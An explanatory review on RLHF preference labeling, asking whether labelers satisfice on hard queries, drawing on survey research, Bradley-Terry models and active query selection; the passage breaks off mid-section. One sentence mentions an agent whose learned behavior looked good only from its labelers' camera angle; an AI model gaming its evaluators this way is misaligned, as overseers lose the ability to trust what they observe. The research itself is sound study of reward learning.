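# Do people answer the most informative preference questions worst? Labeler satisficing and query difficulty in reward learning

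## What is a preference query, and what makes an answer wrong?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it for qualities, such as helpfulness, that are easier to recognize than to define in code. They pay or ask people, called labelers, to read two or more outputs and pick the best one. Each such request is a preference query. The developers use thousands of the labelers' answers to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs by how much people would prefer them. They then adjust the original system so that its outputs score higher.

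The scores depend on the answers, and labelers have limited time and patience. Survey researchers have long held that people take shortcuts when a question is hard. Engineers often pick queries whose answers their model cannot yet predict, and those may be hard for people too. If both are true, the answers that most influence the scores are also the least reliable.

### From the labeler's screen to the reward model

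MultiPref is a public dataset of about 10,000 preference queries, each answered by four labelers. In one query, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One chatbot response is 356 words long and goes through a numbered list of factors, while the other is 53 words long and begins by saying that the choice depends on personal preference. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives this pair as an example of labeler disagreement. Each labeler could choose either response or call a tie, and could mark a preference as slight or significant.

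Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales with no tie. Before training, developers commonly reduce the reply to a binary record of which output won, so a labeler who hesitated and one who was certain produce the same record. Winning also doesn't mean that the output is correct. Both necklace answers could be poor, and the record would still show a winner.

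The usual link between such records and a score is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a labeler prefers output A to output B:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r is the reward model's score. If the long necklace answer scores 1.5 and the short one 0.5, the gap is 1, and the formula predicts that labelers choose the long answer 73% of the time. With a gap of 3 it predicts 95%, and with a gap of 0.1 it predicts 52.5%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction.

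Training works in the other direction, from choices to scores. It adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and an improbable choice moves them further. If the labeler picks the long answer, which the formula gave a 73% chance, training widens the gap between the scores by an amount proportional to the remaining 27%. If the labeler picks the short one, training narrows the gap by an amount proportional to 73%, nearly three times as much. The record doesn't show whether the labeler made that surprising choice because they really prefer short answers or because they were tired.

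The formula allows for some inconsistency and predicts more of it when scores are close. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes an extended version that multiplies the gap by a coefficient β, which is higher for a more reliable labeler. With β at 0.5, the 73% in the necklace case falls to 62%. The plain formula in effect sets β to 1 for every labeler and every query. It therefore can't represent a labeler who is careful with easy queries and careless with hard ones, or whose mistakes all favor the longer answer. Those errors matter here, unlike near-random choices between two outputs of almost equal value, which the formula already predicts.

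### Error, disagreement and the wrong standard

From here on, a label error means an answer that differs from the one the same labeler would give after careful thought. Someone makes a label error if they would prefer the short necklace answer after reading both carefully, but click on the long one because it looks thorough. Because the standard is the labeler's own judgment, researchers can look for errors by asking labelers to reconsider their answers. *VariErr NLI* (2024) did this for a task in which annotators judge how the meanings of two sentences relate. The annotators explained their labels and then re-checked them, which let the researchers separate labels that the annotators themselves no longer accepted from differing labels that were all plausible.

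Two labelers can make opposite choices and both be right, because one may want the full list of factors and the other a quick reply. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, a similar dataset from NVIDIA. They read samples of these pairs and judged that more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as verbosity, complexity or an unclear prompt. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) takes this to mean that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than a quarter of such cases.

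That reading may give the labels too much credit. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts, and a labeler who likes long answers makes the same choice as one who picks the longer answer to avoid reading both. Finding that length caused a disagreement therefore doesn't show that anyone thought carefully about it.

A labeler can also think carefully but apply the wrong standard. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which one person may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. A person who always reads it as informative may give the same answers each time, and so show high test-retest agreement, even though those answers measure something the developers did not ask about. More effort from the labeler would not fix this, but clearer instructions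 might.

Whether a labeler's standard is wrong depends on the labeler's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Labelers may extend the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time to decide, in which case the designers can overrule them. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public whose decision settles the matter and need not match a correct answer. A careless click serves none of these purposes. This is one reason to define label error by the labeler's own careful answer and to leave open whose standard should prevail.

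This definition is less clear when the labeler has no settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues point to decades of survey evidence that people answer questions on subjects they have no opinion about, and that they often form preferences on the spot from whatever comes to mind. If a labeler would not prefer either output even after careful thought, then no answer they give is an error. If the scale offers no tie, they can only guess.

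### Why agreement is not accuracy

Researchers rarely know what a labeler would have said after careful thought. They can easily measure agreement between labelers, but published work often omits even that. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which gave no agreement statistics in their methodology sections.

Agreement among labelers is some evidence that a label is correct. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, had an expert judge 120 comments that crowd workers had already labeled as anti-immigrant or not. The expert agreed with the majority label on 96.3% of the 81 comments where the crowd was unanimous, and on 71.8% of the 39 where it was split. For a yes-or-no question with a fairly settled meaning, a split vote is therefore a useful warning that the majority label may be wrong.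 The 71.8% is harder to interpret, because some of the split comments may be ambiguous enough that a second expert would have disagreed with the first.

The inference fails when labelers share a bias. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers with trained experts on 21 components of empathy, and the crowd's average ratings were higher on 18. Recruiting more crowd workers would make the average more stable but would not bring it closer to the experts' ratings. The researchers suggest that the two groups may have applied different criteria, so the gap probably reflects different standards more than carelessness, but carelessness can produce the same pattern. If all four labelers of the necklace pair choose the longer answer because it is longer, they agree perfectly without comparing the content.

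Low agreement is just as ambiguous, because four attentive people with different tastes will disagree. Coyne therefore accepts agreement as a check when labelers extend the designers' views or report on facts, but not when they stand in for a varied population, since there is no reason to expect them to agree.

### Three ways for a query to be hard

"Hard" covers at least three different things in this field, and they have different consequences for the answers.

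In a close pair, the two outputs are nearly equal in value to the labeler. Lambert gives an example from his own use of ChatGPT, which showed him two replies so similar in content that he uses them to illustrate how noisy preference data can be. Extra effort may not help much with such a pair, since there is little difference to find. A single mistaken choice also does little harm, because the losing output was almost as good, though the effect of such mistakes on a reward model over thousands of pairs is a separate question.

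Other queries are hard because the outputs take a lot of work to read or check. In one HelpSteer2 pair, the user asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group of integers, and one reply brings in the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing prime numbers. A mathematician would see the problem at once, but someone without the background has to look it up or go by how confident the reply sounds. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that people judging language models tend to favor assertiveness over factuality, because facts are hard to check without outside help. They also describe an agent whose learned behavior looked good only from its labelers' camera angle. The gap in value can be very large in such cases, so a wrong answer teaches the reward model something seriously false. But time, expertise or better tools can reduce the difficulty.

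The necklace pair is hard because each answer is better in a different respect. Reading both takes a couple of minutes and there is hardly anything to check, but the labeler still has to weigh thoroughness against brevity. Labelers face a similar trade-off when one reply is more useful and the other is safer. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a person who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, so a labeler whose answer changes from one day to the next was not necessarily careless either time. The change could also mean that the labeler avoided the trade-off and chose by length.

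A single query can be hard in more than one of these ways. Two long technical reports may be hard to check and also nearly equal in value, and a query that involves a trade-off may or may not have options of similar value. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the gap in value, so it predicts the same reliability for two one-line greetings as for two ten-page proofs with the same gap. A study that finds more errors on "difficult" queries may therefore have found something the formula already predicts or something it leaves out, depending on which kind of difficulty the researchers varied.

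### Choosing the queries, and who still answers them

Developers can generate far more pairs than they can have labeled. Active selection lets the learner choose which pairs to send to labelers, usually based on model uncertainty, which is how uncertain its prediction of the answer is. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, presents a system that continually estimates the quality of candidate responses and picks the two whose comparison should be most informative. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the intuition that near-ties are the most ambiguous pairs and therefore the informative ones to query. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that selecting only for informativeness can produce queries that people find hard to answer, but they add that some measures tend to favor easier queries. One such measure is information gain, the expected fall in the learner's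 uncertainty.

AI judges now answer some of these queries in place of people, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes as replacing the human comparison probability with an AI proxy. For tasks such as mathematics, developers can often drop preferences and reward outputs that pass an automatic check. Both changes save money. In *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, a 2026 lecture, Lambert estimates that one human preference costs $1 to $10 or more and an AI preference costs less than a cent.

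Human labels are still in use. Anthropic stated in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it uses crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the post-training data for its Gemini models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* guide describes a pipeline that combines RLHF with automatically checkable rewards and distillation from specialized teacher models, but we can't tell from the presence of an RLHF stage alone how many of the labels came from people. Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

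He also reports that in recent academic work the best mixture sends most queries to AI judges and the hard ones to people. This makes the reliability of human answers on hard queries more important than it was when people labeled everything. The arrangement would work poorly if labelers responded to those queries by satisficing, the survey researchers' term for giving an acceptable answer instead of doing the work that the best one needs. Whether they do this on the queries a learner relies on most depends on whether informative queries tend to be hard for people to answer, and whether hard queries in general get worse answers.

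## Do hard survey questions produce shortcut answers?

The psychologist Jon Krosnick set out the standard theory of shortcut answers in 1991. *Survey Research*, his later review, describes the four steps of answering carefully, which he calls optimizing (Krosnick, 1999). Respondents interpret the question, search their memory for relevant information, combine what they find into a judgment, and pick the answer that fits it best. For example, a careful respondent who is asked whether unemployment or crime is the more important problem facing the country must decide what "important" means, recall what they know about both, weigh one against the other, and choose.

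That is a lot of work for one answer, and a questionnaire may contain dozens of questions, so respondents may lose interest. In weak satisficing, they go through the same steps less carefully, for instance by recalling only one news story about crime. In strong satisficing, they skip recall and judgment. They read the question superficially and choose an answer that will look reasonable, using a cue in the wording if there is one and otherwise choosing at random. Krosnick treats optimizing and strong satisficing as the ends of a scale, with many degrees of effort in between.

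The degree of satisficing matters for a reward model. A labeler who skims both necklace answers still chooses partly by preference, which roughly corresponds to a lower β, the reliability coefficient in the extended Bradley-Terry formula. A labeler who clicks at random has a β of zero, so the formula gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, however far apart their scores are.

### Difficulty, ability and motivation

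Krosnick attributes satisficing to task difficulty, low ability and low motivation. A task is more difficult when the question is hard to interpret, when the relevant information is hard to recall or combine, when an interviewer reads quickly, or when something distracts the respondent. Ability, in his account, includes general mental skill, practice at thinking about the topic and having a ready-made opinion. Motivation depends on whether people enjoy thinking, care about the topic and believe the survey is useful, and on how tired they are.

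He expected the causes to multiply each other's effects. Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, a systematic review of 141 articles, give his formula:

likelihood of satisficing = (a1 × task difficulty) / (a2 × ability × a3 × motivation)

The a's are weights. Suppose they all equal 1 and a respondent scores 2 on both ability and motivation. Raising the difficulty from 4 to 8 then raises the ratio from 1 to 2. For someone with the same motivation but an ability of 1, the same change raises it from 2 to 4, twice the increase. The ratio can exceed 1, so it can rank situations but can't be a true probability.

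Under Krosnick's formula, a harder question increases shortcut answers most among people who are less able or less motivated. If the effects of difficulty, ability and motivation just added up, the increase would be the same for everyone. A study that varies only difficulty therefore tests only part of the theory.

### What a shortcut looks like in the answers

Researchers can't observe these steps directly, so they look for patterns that careful answering wouldn't produce. The pattern they have tested most thoroughly against question difficulty is the order effect, in which people choose an option more often because of its place in the list. Which places are favored depends on whether people read the list or hear it.

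Respondents who read a list of options on paper or on a screen usually start at the top and consider one option at a time. People tend to look for reasons in favor of whatever they are considering, and since most survey options are reasonable, they usually find one or two. By the time they reach the later options, they may be tired, and their thoughts about the earlier ones interfere. A weak satisficer is more likely to choose an early option, either because they consider the later ones only briefly or because they stop at the first acceptable one.

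In a telephone survey, the interviewer starts reading the second option before the respondent has had time to think about the first, and pauses only after the last. The respondent therefore thinks longest about the last option, finds reasons to choose it, and remembers it best. Some people may go back to the first option and work forward, but this takes more effort, so Krosnick expects satisficers to do it less often. The studies he reviewed fit this account well. Order effects in visual lists of separate options always favored early options, while those in spoken lists nearly always favored late ones.

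Rating scales are an exception, because people tend to choose a point more often when it comes early, even if an interviewer reads the scale aloud. Krosnick argues that this happens because a person's attitude usually covers a range of points on the scale, and the person picks the first one in that range.

A labeler who compares two chatbot responses on a screen is more like the person reading a list, so the theory predicts some advantage for whichever response they read first, as long as it is acceptable. Thinking carefully about an implausible option gives the labeler no reasons to choose it and may even count against it.

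Agreeing with whatever a question asserts is another sign of satisficing. People who look first for reasons to agree may tire before they reach reasons to disagree, which is weak satisficing. Others may agree without considering the statement, because agreeing is polite. Krosnick reports that across seven studies an average of 22% of people agreed with both a statement and its reverse, while 10% disagreed with both. In more than 40 studies, answers to pairs of contradictory statements had an average correlation of only −0.22, when consistent answers should have produced a strongly negative one.

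When a survey asks for ratings of many items on one scale, a respondent can save effort by giving them all the same rating. In *Satisficing*, Krosnick and Alwin (1987) looked for this in the General Social Survey, a large face-to-face American survey. A random third of its 1,468 respondents in 1980 rated how important it was for a child to have each of 13 qualities, such as honesty, good manners and self-control. Almost 10% gave all 13 the same rating, and another 10.9% did so for all but one or two. Less educated respondents varied their ratings less, as the theory predicts. Parents, who presumably cared more about the topic, varied theirs no more than other people.

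Rushing is harder to interpret, because a quick answer may come from someone who skipped the thinking or from someone who already had a settled opinion. Random answers are even harder, because a single one looks like any other answer. Roberts and colleagues found that only two of 141 articles used random answering as a sign of satisficing. This is a serious gap for preference queries, because clicking at random is the easiest shortcut when there are only two outputs to choose from.

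### Do harder questions get more of these answers?

In 1927 Mathews found stronger order effects as questions became more difficult and as respondents became tired. Around 1950 Payne found more order effects in longer questions and in questions with words that were difficult to understand. Krosnick reports both results without sample sizes, so it is hard to tell how strong the evidence is. He also reports results that do not fit this pattern. McClendon (1986) found no relation between the number of words in a question and the size of the order effect. Mingay and Greenwell (1989) studied rating scales that interviewers read aloud. Respondents with more limited cognitive skills favored the early points more, as expected, but the interviewers' reading speed made no difference, even though a fast pace presumably makes the task harder.

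The most substantial test is *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007), which analyzed 548 experiments in Gallup telephone polls. The experiments averaged 853 people, and each used a question with two options. About half the people, chosen at random, heard the options in one order and the rest heard the reverse. On average, an option gained 2.19 percentage points when the interviewer read it last. The option read last gained significantly in 19.2% of the experiments, and the option read first did so in only 1.8%.

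The shift would be exactly this size if 2.19% of respondents always picked the last option and everyone else ignored the order. The true share of satisficers could be much larger, because some may favor the first option and cancel out others who favor the last, and those who choose at random don't shift the result.

Holbrook and colleagues scored each question's difficulty as the average of its number of sentences, words per sentence and letters per word, each scaled from 0 to 1. An increase of 0.1 in this score was associated with an order effect nearly 2 points larger. Order effects were another 1.92 points larger when the options were full sentences rather than single words. They also grew by about 0.03 points for each earlier question in the interview.

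Difficulty mattered far more for less educated respondents. The same increase of 0.1 went with about 2.8 extra points among people who hadn't finished high school, 2.1 among those with only a high school education, and 0.1, statistically indistinguishable from zero, among those with at least some college. Krosnick's formula predicts this pattern, and Holbrook and colleagues describe it as the first support for an interaction between ability and difficulty in order effects. Long words and sentences may therefore do little harm when a labeler has the education to follow a query easily.

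These experiments randomized the order of the options but not the difficulty of the questions. Gallup's staff may have written longer sentences for less familiar subjects, so unfamiliarity rather than sentence length could have led respondents to take the shortcut. Over the telephone, a long option may also make respondents forget an earlier one, even when they are trying hard. Labelers can reread the first response, so that part of the effect shouldn't carry over to them.

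The review by Roberts and colleagues is broader but less precise. Of the 78 articles it covered that looked at difficulty, 58 reported a statistically significant effect, in either direction, on the signs of satisficing. The articles studied very different kinds of difficulty. Twenty-three compared survey modes, such as web and telephone, 21 compared question formats, and only 10 compared simple with complex judgments, which is closest to what makes a preference query hard. Two team members reading the same article agreed only 73% of the time on whether it had studied difficulty, before the lead author settled their disagreements.

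Few researchers have manipulated difficulty directly. Schwarz and colleagues came close in 1992, when they removed a strong order effect by first asking other questions on the same topic. Krosnick interprets this to mean that the earlier questions brought relevant knowledge to mind and made a careful answer easier. *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures* randomly assigned university students and paid participants from the website Mechanical Turk to survey formats that the researchers expected to differ in difficulty. Difficulty and motivation both predicted satisficing.

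In *Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time*, Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2023) ran one of the more careful recent experiments, giving about 2,600 members of a German online panel six rounds of questions. Some people answered the same questions in every round, while others saw them only in the last. In each round, the researchers randomly gave people one of two versions of a question and compared the answers to measure how many depended on the question's form. They found satisficing in every round and no change over time.

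Familiar questions should be easier to answer, so if difficulty were the main cause, satisficing should have fallen among people who saw the same questions repeatedly. Boredom may have canceled the gain, though. The researchers recognized this possibility and predicted a change without saying in which direction. Between 36% and 47% of respondents had also left by the last round, and those who stayed may have been unusually willing to make an effort.

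### Hard to understand or hard to decide

Most of these studies made a question harder to understand. In a close pair, the labeler may understand both outputs but be unsure which is better. There is little survey evidence on that kind of difficulty, and it doesn't favor the theory. Krosnick and Schuman found in 1988 that order effects were no stronger among people who were less certain of their opinions, had weaker feelings about the issue or thought it less important. In his review, Krosnick describes this as the only surprise in the evidence on order effects. The same kinds of people were also no more likely to agree with whatever a question asserted.

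This may be the most relevant result in the survey literature for preference queries. It suggests that a nearly indifferent labeler doesn't necessarily stop thinking. But the researchers compared people by how certain they said they were, and didn't give the same people both close and distant options. Indifferent respondents may also differ from confident ones in ways that hide an effect.

People can give unstable answers without taking shortcuts. Kuncel found that answers are least stable when a person's position is near the boundary between two scale points. Alwin and Krosnick (1991), in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, give explanations for this instability other than carelessness. Some respondents have no real attitude to report. Others have mixed feelings, or know what they think but can't tell which scale point matches it. A person whose opinion lies halfway between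 "agree" and "strongly agree" can think hard both times they are asked and still give different answers.

A choice between two outputs has one boundary, the point where the labeler values both equally. Close pairs are near that point by definition, so Kuncel's finding implies that even attentive labelers will give unstable answers to them. To show that labelers also take shortcuts on close pairs, a researcher would have to find more errors than the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, or errors that all favor the same surface feature.

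### Other explanations for the same patterns

A respondent can produce any of these signs without satisficing. In ordinary conversation, speakers often give background first and the important part last. Krosnick cites experiments in which respondents gave more weight to later information in a question because they assumed the researcher considered it more important. Someone who does this is trying to cooperate, but their answers could still show an order effect in favor of late options.

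Agreement has at least two possible explanations besides satisficing. Psychologists have usually attributed it to an agreeable personality, and sociologists to deference toward interviewers of higher status. A person's tendency to agree is fairly stable over months, with a correlation of 0.75 after one month and 0.67 after four, which fits a trait better than a lapse of effort on a particular question. The correlation falls to about 0.35 over four years, so the tendency can't be a fixed trait. As many studies have failed to find a link with social status as have found one. Krosnick argues that only satisficing explains why people agree more when questions are difficult and when they are tired. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how much of the agreement in any one survey comes from satisficing.

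Identical ratings can also be sincere, since a respondent may think that honesty, self-control and good manners are all extremely important for a child. Krosnick and Alwin acknowledge that their measure is crude.

Some signs of satisficing fit the theory better than others. Roberts and colleagues counted how many articles reported significant effects in the predicted direction and how many reported them in the opposite direction. Their counts combine the effects of difficulty, ability and motivation.

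| Sign of satisficing | Articles that studied it | Effects that fit the theory | Effects that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order effects | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| "Don't know" answers | 38 | 24 | 8 |
| Identical ratings | 37 | 15 | 12 |
| Agreement with any statement | 24 | 8 | 6 |
| Pace of the interview or answers | 20 | 10 | 8 |

The evidence is fairly favorable for order effects and "don't know" answers, but close to evenly split for speed and identical ratings. Journals tend to publish positive results, so the true balance is probably less favorable. Support is also mixed for Krosnick's expectation that the causes of satisficing multiply one another's effects. Of the 64 articles that studied more than one cause, 32 reported a significant interaction.

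Part of the problem is that researchers rarely test the theory in ways that could refute it. Roberts and colleagues observe that when a study finds no effect, researchers usually conclude that satisficing didn't occur in that survey and seldom question the theory. Few studies measure effort directly, even by asking respondents how hard they tried. Without such a measure, researchers reason in a circle if they infer that a question was difficult because people took shortcuts, then explain the shortcuts by the difficulty. Even so, the Gallup experiments randomized option order and found an interaction with education, which is hard to explain unless the difficulty of understanding a question plays some role. The evidence is therefore stronger for that kind of difficulty than for any other.

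### Consistent answers can still be bad answers

Researchers often check data by testing whether people's answers are consistent, but satisficing can make this check misleading. Suppose each answer is the sum of the respondent's real opinion and a habit, such as always choosing a high number. The habit shifts all of a respondent's answers equally but differs between respondents, so it makes answers correlate even when the items are unrelated. If real opinions on two unrelated items each have a variance of 1, and the habit adds 1 to each variance, the correlation between the answers rises from 0 to 0.5.

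In the experiment with students and Mechanical Turk participants, people who satisficed in the first part of the study gave more internally consistent answers in the second part, meaning that items designed to measure the same trait agreed more closely. Different measures of the same trait also agreed more closely, which researchers usually take as a sign of validity. But measures of different traits became harder to tell apart. A researcher who looked only at the first two results would have concluded that the satisficers' data were better.

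Alwin and Krosnick explain why consistent answers are weak evidence that a measure is valid. In the statistical sense, reliability is the share of the variation in answers that doesn't come from random error. A good measure needs reliability, because without it answers can't predict anything else well. But they warn that "it would be a grave error to infer validity from reliability." A systematic habit, such as always picking the longer response, counts toward reliability just as a real opinion does.

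Giving nearly identical ratings can also change what researchers conclude. Earlier studies that asked parents to rank children's qualities found that parents who valued obedience and good manners put less value on independence of mind. In the ratings that Krosnick and Alwin analyzed, the correlation between these two sets of values was only −0.12. As they removed more of the respondents who gave nearly identical ratings, it moved as far as −0.47. They took this as evidence that satisficing had hidden the real relationship. But their procedure also removes people who sincerely value everything, which makes a stronger negative correlation easier to get. The earlier rankings favor a negative correlation too, because moving one quality up forces another down.

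Kay (2025) tested this more directly with 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Among participants from Connect and Prolific, two websites where researchers recruit paid respondents, answers to most pairs correlated negatively, as they should. Among 1,000 participants from Mechanical Turk, more than 96% of the pairs correlated positively. The usual attention checks didn't solve the problem. If Kay had used only statements that pointed in the same direction, the Mechanical Turk answers could have looked highly consistent. The statements were very easy, so difficulty can't be the main reason for these answers. Low motivation is more likely.

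Estimates of how much satisficing damages survey data vary. Kraemer and colleagues found that it shifted individual survey estimates by 15% or more and could also change the associations between variables. In *Assessing survey satisficing*, Vriesema and Gehlbach (2019) found that satisficing was common in a survey of 409,721 American schoolchildren but did less harm to the data than they had expected. Shortcuts probably do less harm when spread evenly over a large survey than when concentrated on the few questions that a researcher, or a reward model, relies on most.

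## Are the most informative queries the hardest ones?

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the most informative query can be fairly easy for the labeler. When two outputs seem equally good, the labeler finds the query hard and the learner can't predict the answer. Many selection methods treat that unpredictability as a sign that the answer will be informative, though under the formula it often isn't. Easy, informative queries become scarcer as the learner's estimates improve, and the learner can recognize them only if labelers behave as the formula assumes.

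### How much one answer reveals

Suppose two chatbot responses differ only in how many useful points they make. The fuller one makes x more points, and the labeler values each point at w, which the learner is trying to estimate. The labeler's scores for the two responses then differ by wx, and the labeler picks the fuller one with probability p = sigmoid(wx).

As in the training of a reward model, a surprising choice pushes the estimate of w further. The push is proportional to x(1 − p) if the labeler picks the fuller response, and to xp in the other direction if they pick the shorter one. Fisher information, the standard measure of how much an answer reveals about an unknown number, is the average squared push:

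information = p × x²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × x²p² = x²p(1 − p)

After many answers, say n, the typical error in the estimate is about 1 / √(n × information). If the true value of w is 0.6, the formula gives these results:

| Extra useful points (x) | Chance of picking the fuller response | Information in one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 77% | 0.71 |
| 4 | 92% | 1.22 |
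| 6 | 97% | 0.93 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.25 |

When there is no difference in points, the labeler picks at random, so the choice doesn't depend on w. When the difference is ten, the labeler almost always picks the fuller response whether w is 0.6 or 1, so the learner can't tell these values apart. A difference of four is best. A hundred answers to such pairs estimate w with a typical error of 0.09, compared with 0.21 for pairs that differ by one point.

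The most informative gap, u = wx, is the same for every w, although the difference x that produces it depends on w. In terms of u, the information equals u²p(1 − p) / w². Setting its derivative with respect to u to zero gives u × tanh(u/2) = 2, which holds when u is about 2.4. At that gap p is about 0.92, so the question is fairly easy, and the labeler picks the output they prefer about 11 times out of 12.

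The result changes if x is fixed, because the information then depends only on p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5. Suppose the fuller response makes four more points but opens rudely, and the learner already knows that the labeler deducts 2.4 for rudeness. The deduction cancels the value of the extra points, so the labeler is equally likely to pick either response, and the information rises from 1.22 to 16 × 0.25 = 4. Researchers who design choice experiments call this equality in value "utility balance".

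When a labeler is equally likely to pick either response, the answer can be useless to the learner or very informative. If the responses are near-copies, the labeler has nothing to choose between, and the answer reveals almost nothing. With the rude response, a large advantage offsets an equally large disadvantage, and the answer shows whether the learner has estimated the advantage correctly. The labeler has to weigh the two, as with the necklace answers. In theory, then, the queries that are both highly informative and hard are balanced trade-offs rather than pairs of similar texts.

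Reward models for chatbots use many features at once. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) generalize the formula by replacing x² with a matrix built from all the differences between the two outputs, still multiplied by p(1 − p). They conclude that a good set of queries should cover many kinds of difference and use pairs with moderate gaps in reward. They compare a pair with a very large gap to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

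### Choosing by model uncertainty alone

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that has to learn how fast its user wants it to reach for a plate. At first the robot treats every speed from 0 to 10 meters per second as equally likely to be the user's ideal. It then asks whether 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second is better. The answer would rule out half of the range if the user always picked the speed closer to their ideal, but a real user can't tell the two speeds apart.

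The robot in this example uses volume removal, which was then a leading way to choose queries. The robot keeps a list of candidate preferences, each with a probability. After an answer, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that a person with those preferences would have given that answer. The probabilities now add up to less than 1, and the amount lost is the volume removed. The robot picks the query that it expects to remove the most volume.

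A short calculation shows what goes wrong. Let m be the learner's overall prediction, averaged across the candidates, that the labeler will pick the first option. If the labeler does so, the total falls from 1 to m, a loss of 1 − m. If they pick the second option, the loss is m. The expected loss is therefore

m(1 − m) + (1 − m)m = 2m(1 − m)

The volume removal score can't exceed one half, which it reaches when m is 0.5. When the labeler compares two identical options, every candidate predicts a 50% chance of each being chosen, so m is 0.5 and no other query can score higher. But either answer halves every candidate's probability, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 returns them to their previous values, so the learner learns nothing.

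Earlier projects had nevertheless used the method with some success. Bıyık and colleagues argue that it worked because the optimization was hard, so the software rarely found the best-scoring query and instead returned a lower-scoring one that happened to be more useful.

### Subtracting the labeler's uncertainty

Information gain corrects this by asking why the answer is unpredictable. The expected fall in the learner's uncertainty is the difference between two quantities:

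information gain = model uncertainty − labeler uncertainty

Both terms are entropies, which measure unpredictability in bits. A 50-50 choice has an entropy of 1 bit, a 95-5 choice has about 0.29, and a certain one has 0. Model uncertainty is the entropy of the learner's overall prediction. To get labeler uncertainty, the learner calculates the entropy of the answer for a person with each candidate set of preferences, then averages the results. The difference between the two terms is the unpredictability due to the learner's uncertainty about which candidate is correct.

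In the reaching example, suppose that each meter per second away from the ideal speed lowers the user's reward by one unit. Someone whose ideal is 8 prefers 5.1 to 4.9 by only 0.2 units, so the formula predicts that they pick the faster option 55% of the time. Model uncertainty is 1 bit, but labeler uncertainty is about 0.993 bits, so the answer provides about 0.007 bits of information.

The robot could instead ask about 2.5 and 7.5 meters per second. Model uncertainty is still 1 bit, but a user whose ideal is 8 now prefers the faster option by 5 units and picks it 99% of the time. Users whose ideal is close to 5 still find the choice hard. Averaged over all possible users, labeler uncertainty is about 0.26 bits, so the answer provides about 0.74 bits, a hundred times as much as before. The wider pair is more informative only because real people make fewer mistakes on it, since both queries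 split the range at 5 meters per second and would be equally informative if users always answered correctly.

The two kinds of uncertainty can combine in four ways:

| | Labeler sure | Labeler unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Model unsure | High gain, up to 1 bit. Example: 2.5 or 7.5 m/s, before the robot knows anything | Little gain. Example: 4.9 or 5.1 m/s |
| Model sure | Little gain. Example: 2.5 or 7.5 m/s, once the robot knows that the ideal is about 2 | A sign that the model is wrong |

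The ideal query is one whose answer the model can't predict but the labeler is sure of. If the model's assumptions are correct, it can't be confident about a query that leaves the labeler unsure, because the labeler's answer will be close to random. An overconfident model might still predict the answer confidently, for instance if it has learned from past labelers' habits that people always prefer the longer response. An answer would then be useful as a correction, but the model would calculate an information gain close to zero and probably not select the query.

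### What simulated and real users did

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: an abstract mathematical system, a car on a highway, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches for a goal among obstacles. Each query showed two movements. The reward was a weighted sum of features such as speed or distance from an obstacle, and the learner had to find the weights.

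For each task, they drew 100 sets of weights at random to serve as the true preferences of simulated users, who answered according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The learner picked each query from a fixed pool of 500,000. The researchers measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true ones. Information gain learned faster on all four tasks, and its simulated users gave fewer wrong answers:

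| Task | Wrong answers with volume removal | Wrong answers with information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract system | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Driving | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Tossing | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Reaching | 5.1 | 3.5 |

These are averages per simulated user. The difference was clearest in the early queries. But information gain produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than random selection, so its questions were not as hard as the very hard ones from volume removal, but they were not unusually easy either. The simulated users also made mistakes exactly as the learner's model assumed, so the experiment shows that the method works when that model is right, but not how often it is.

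In a second version, users could also answer "About Equal". The researchers modeled this with δ, the smallest difference a person notices:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + r(B) − r(A)))

P(About Equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

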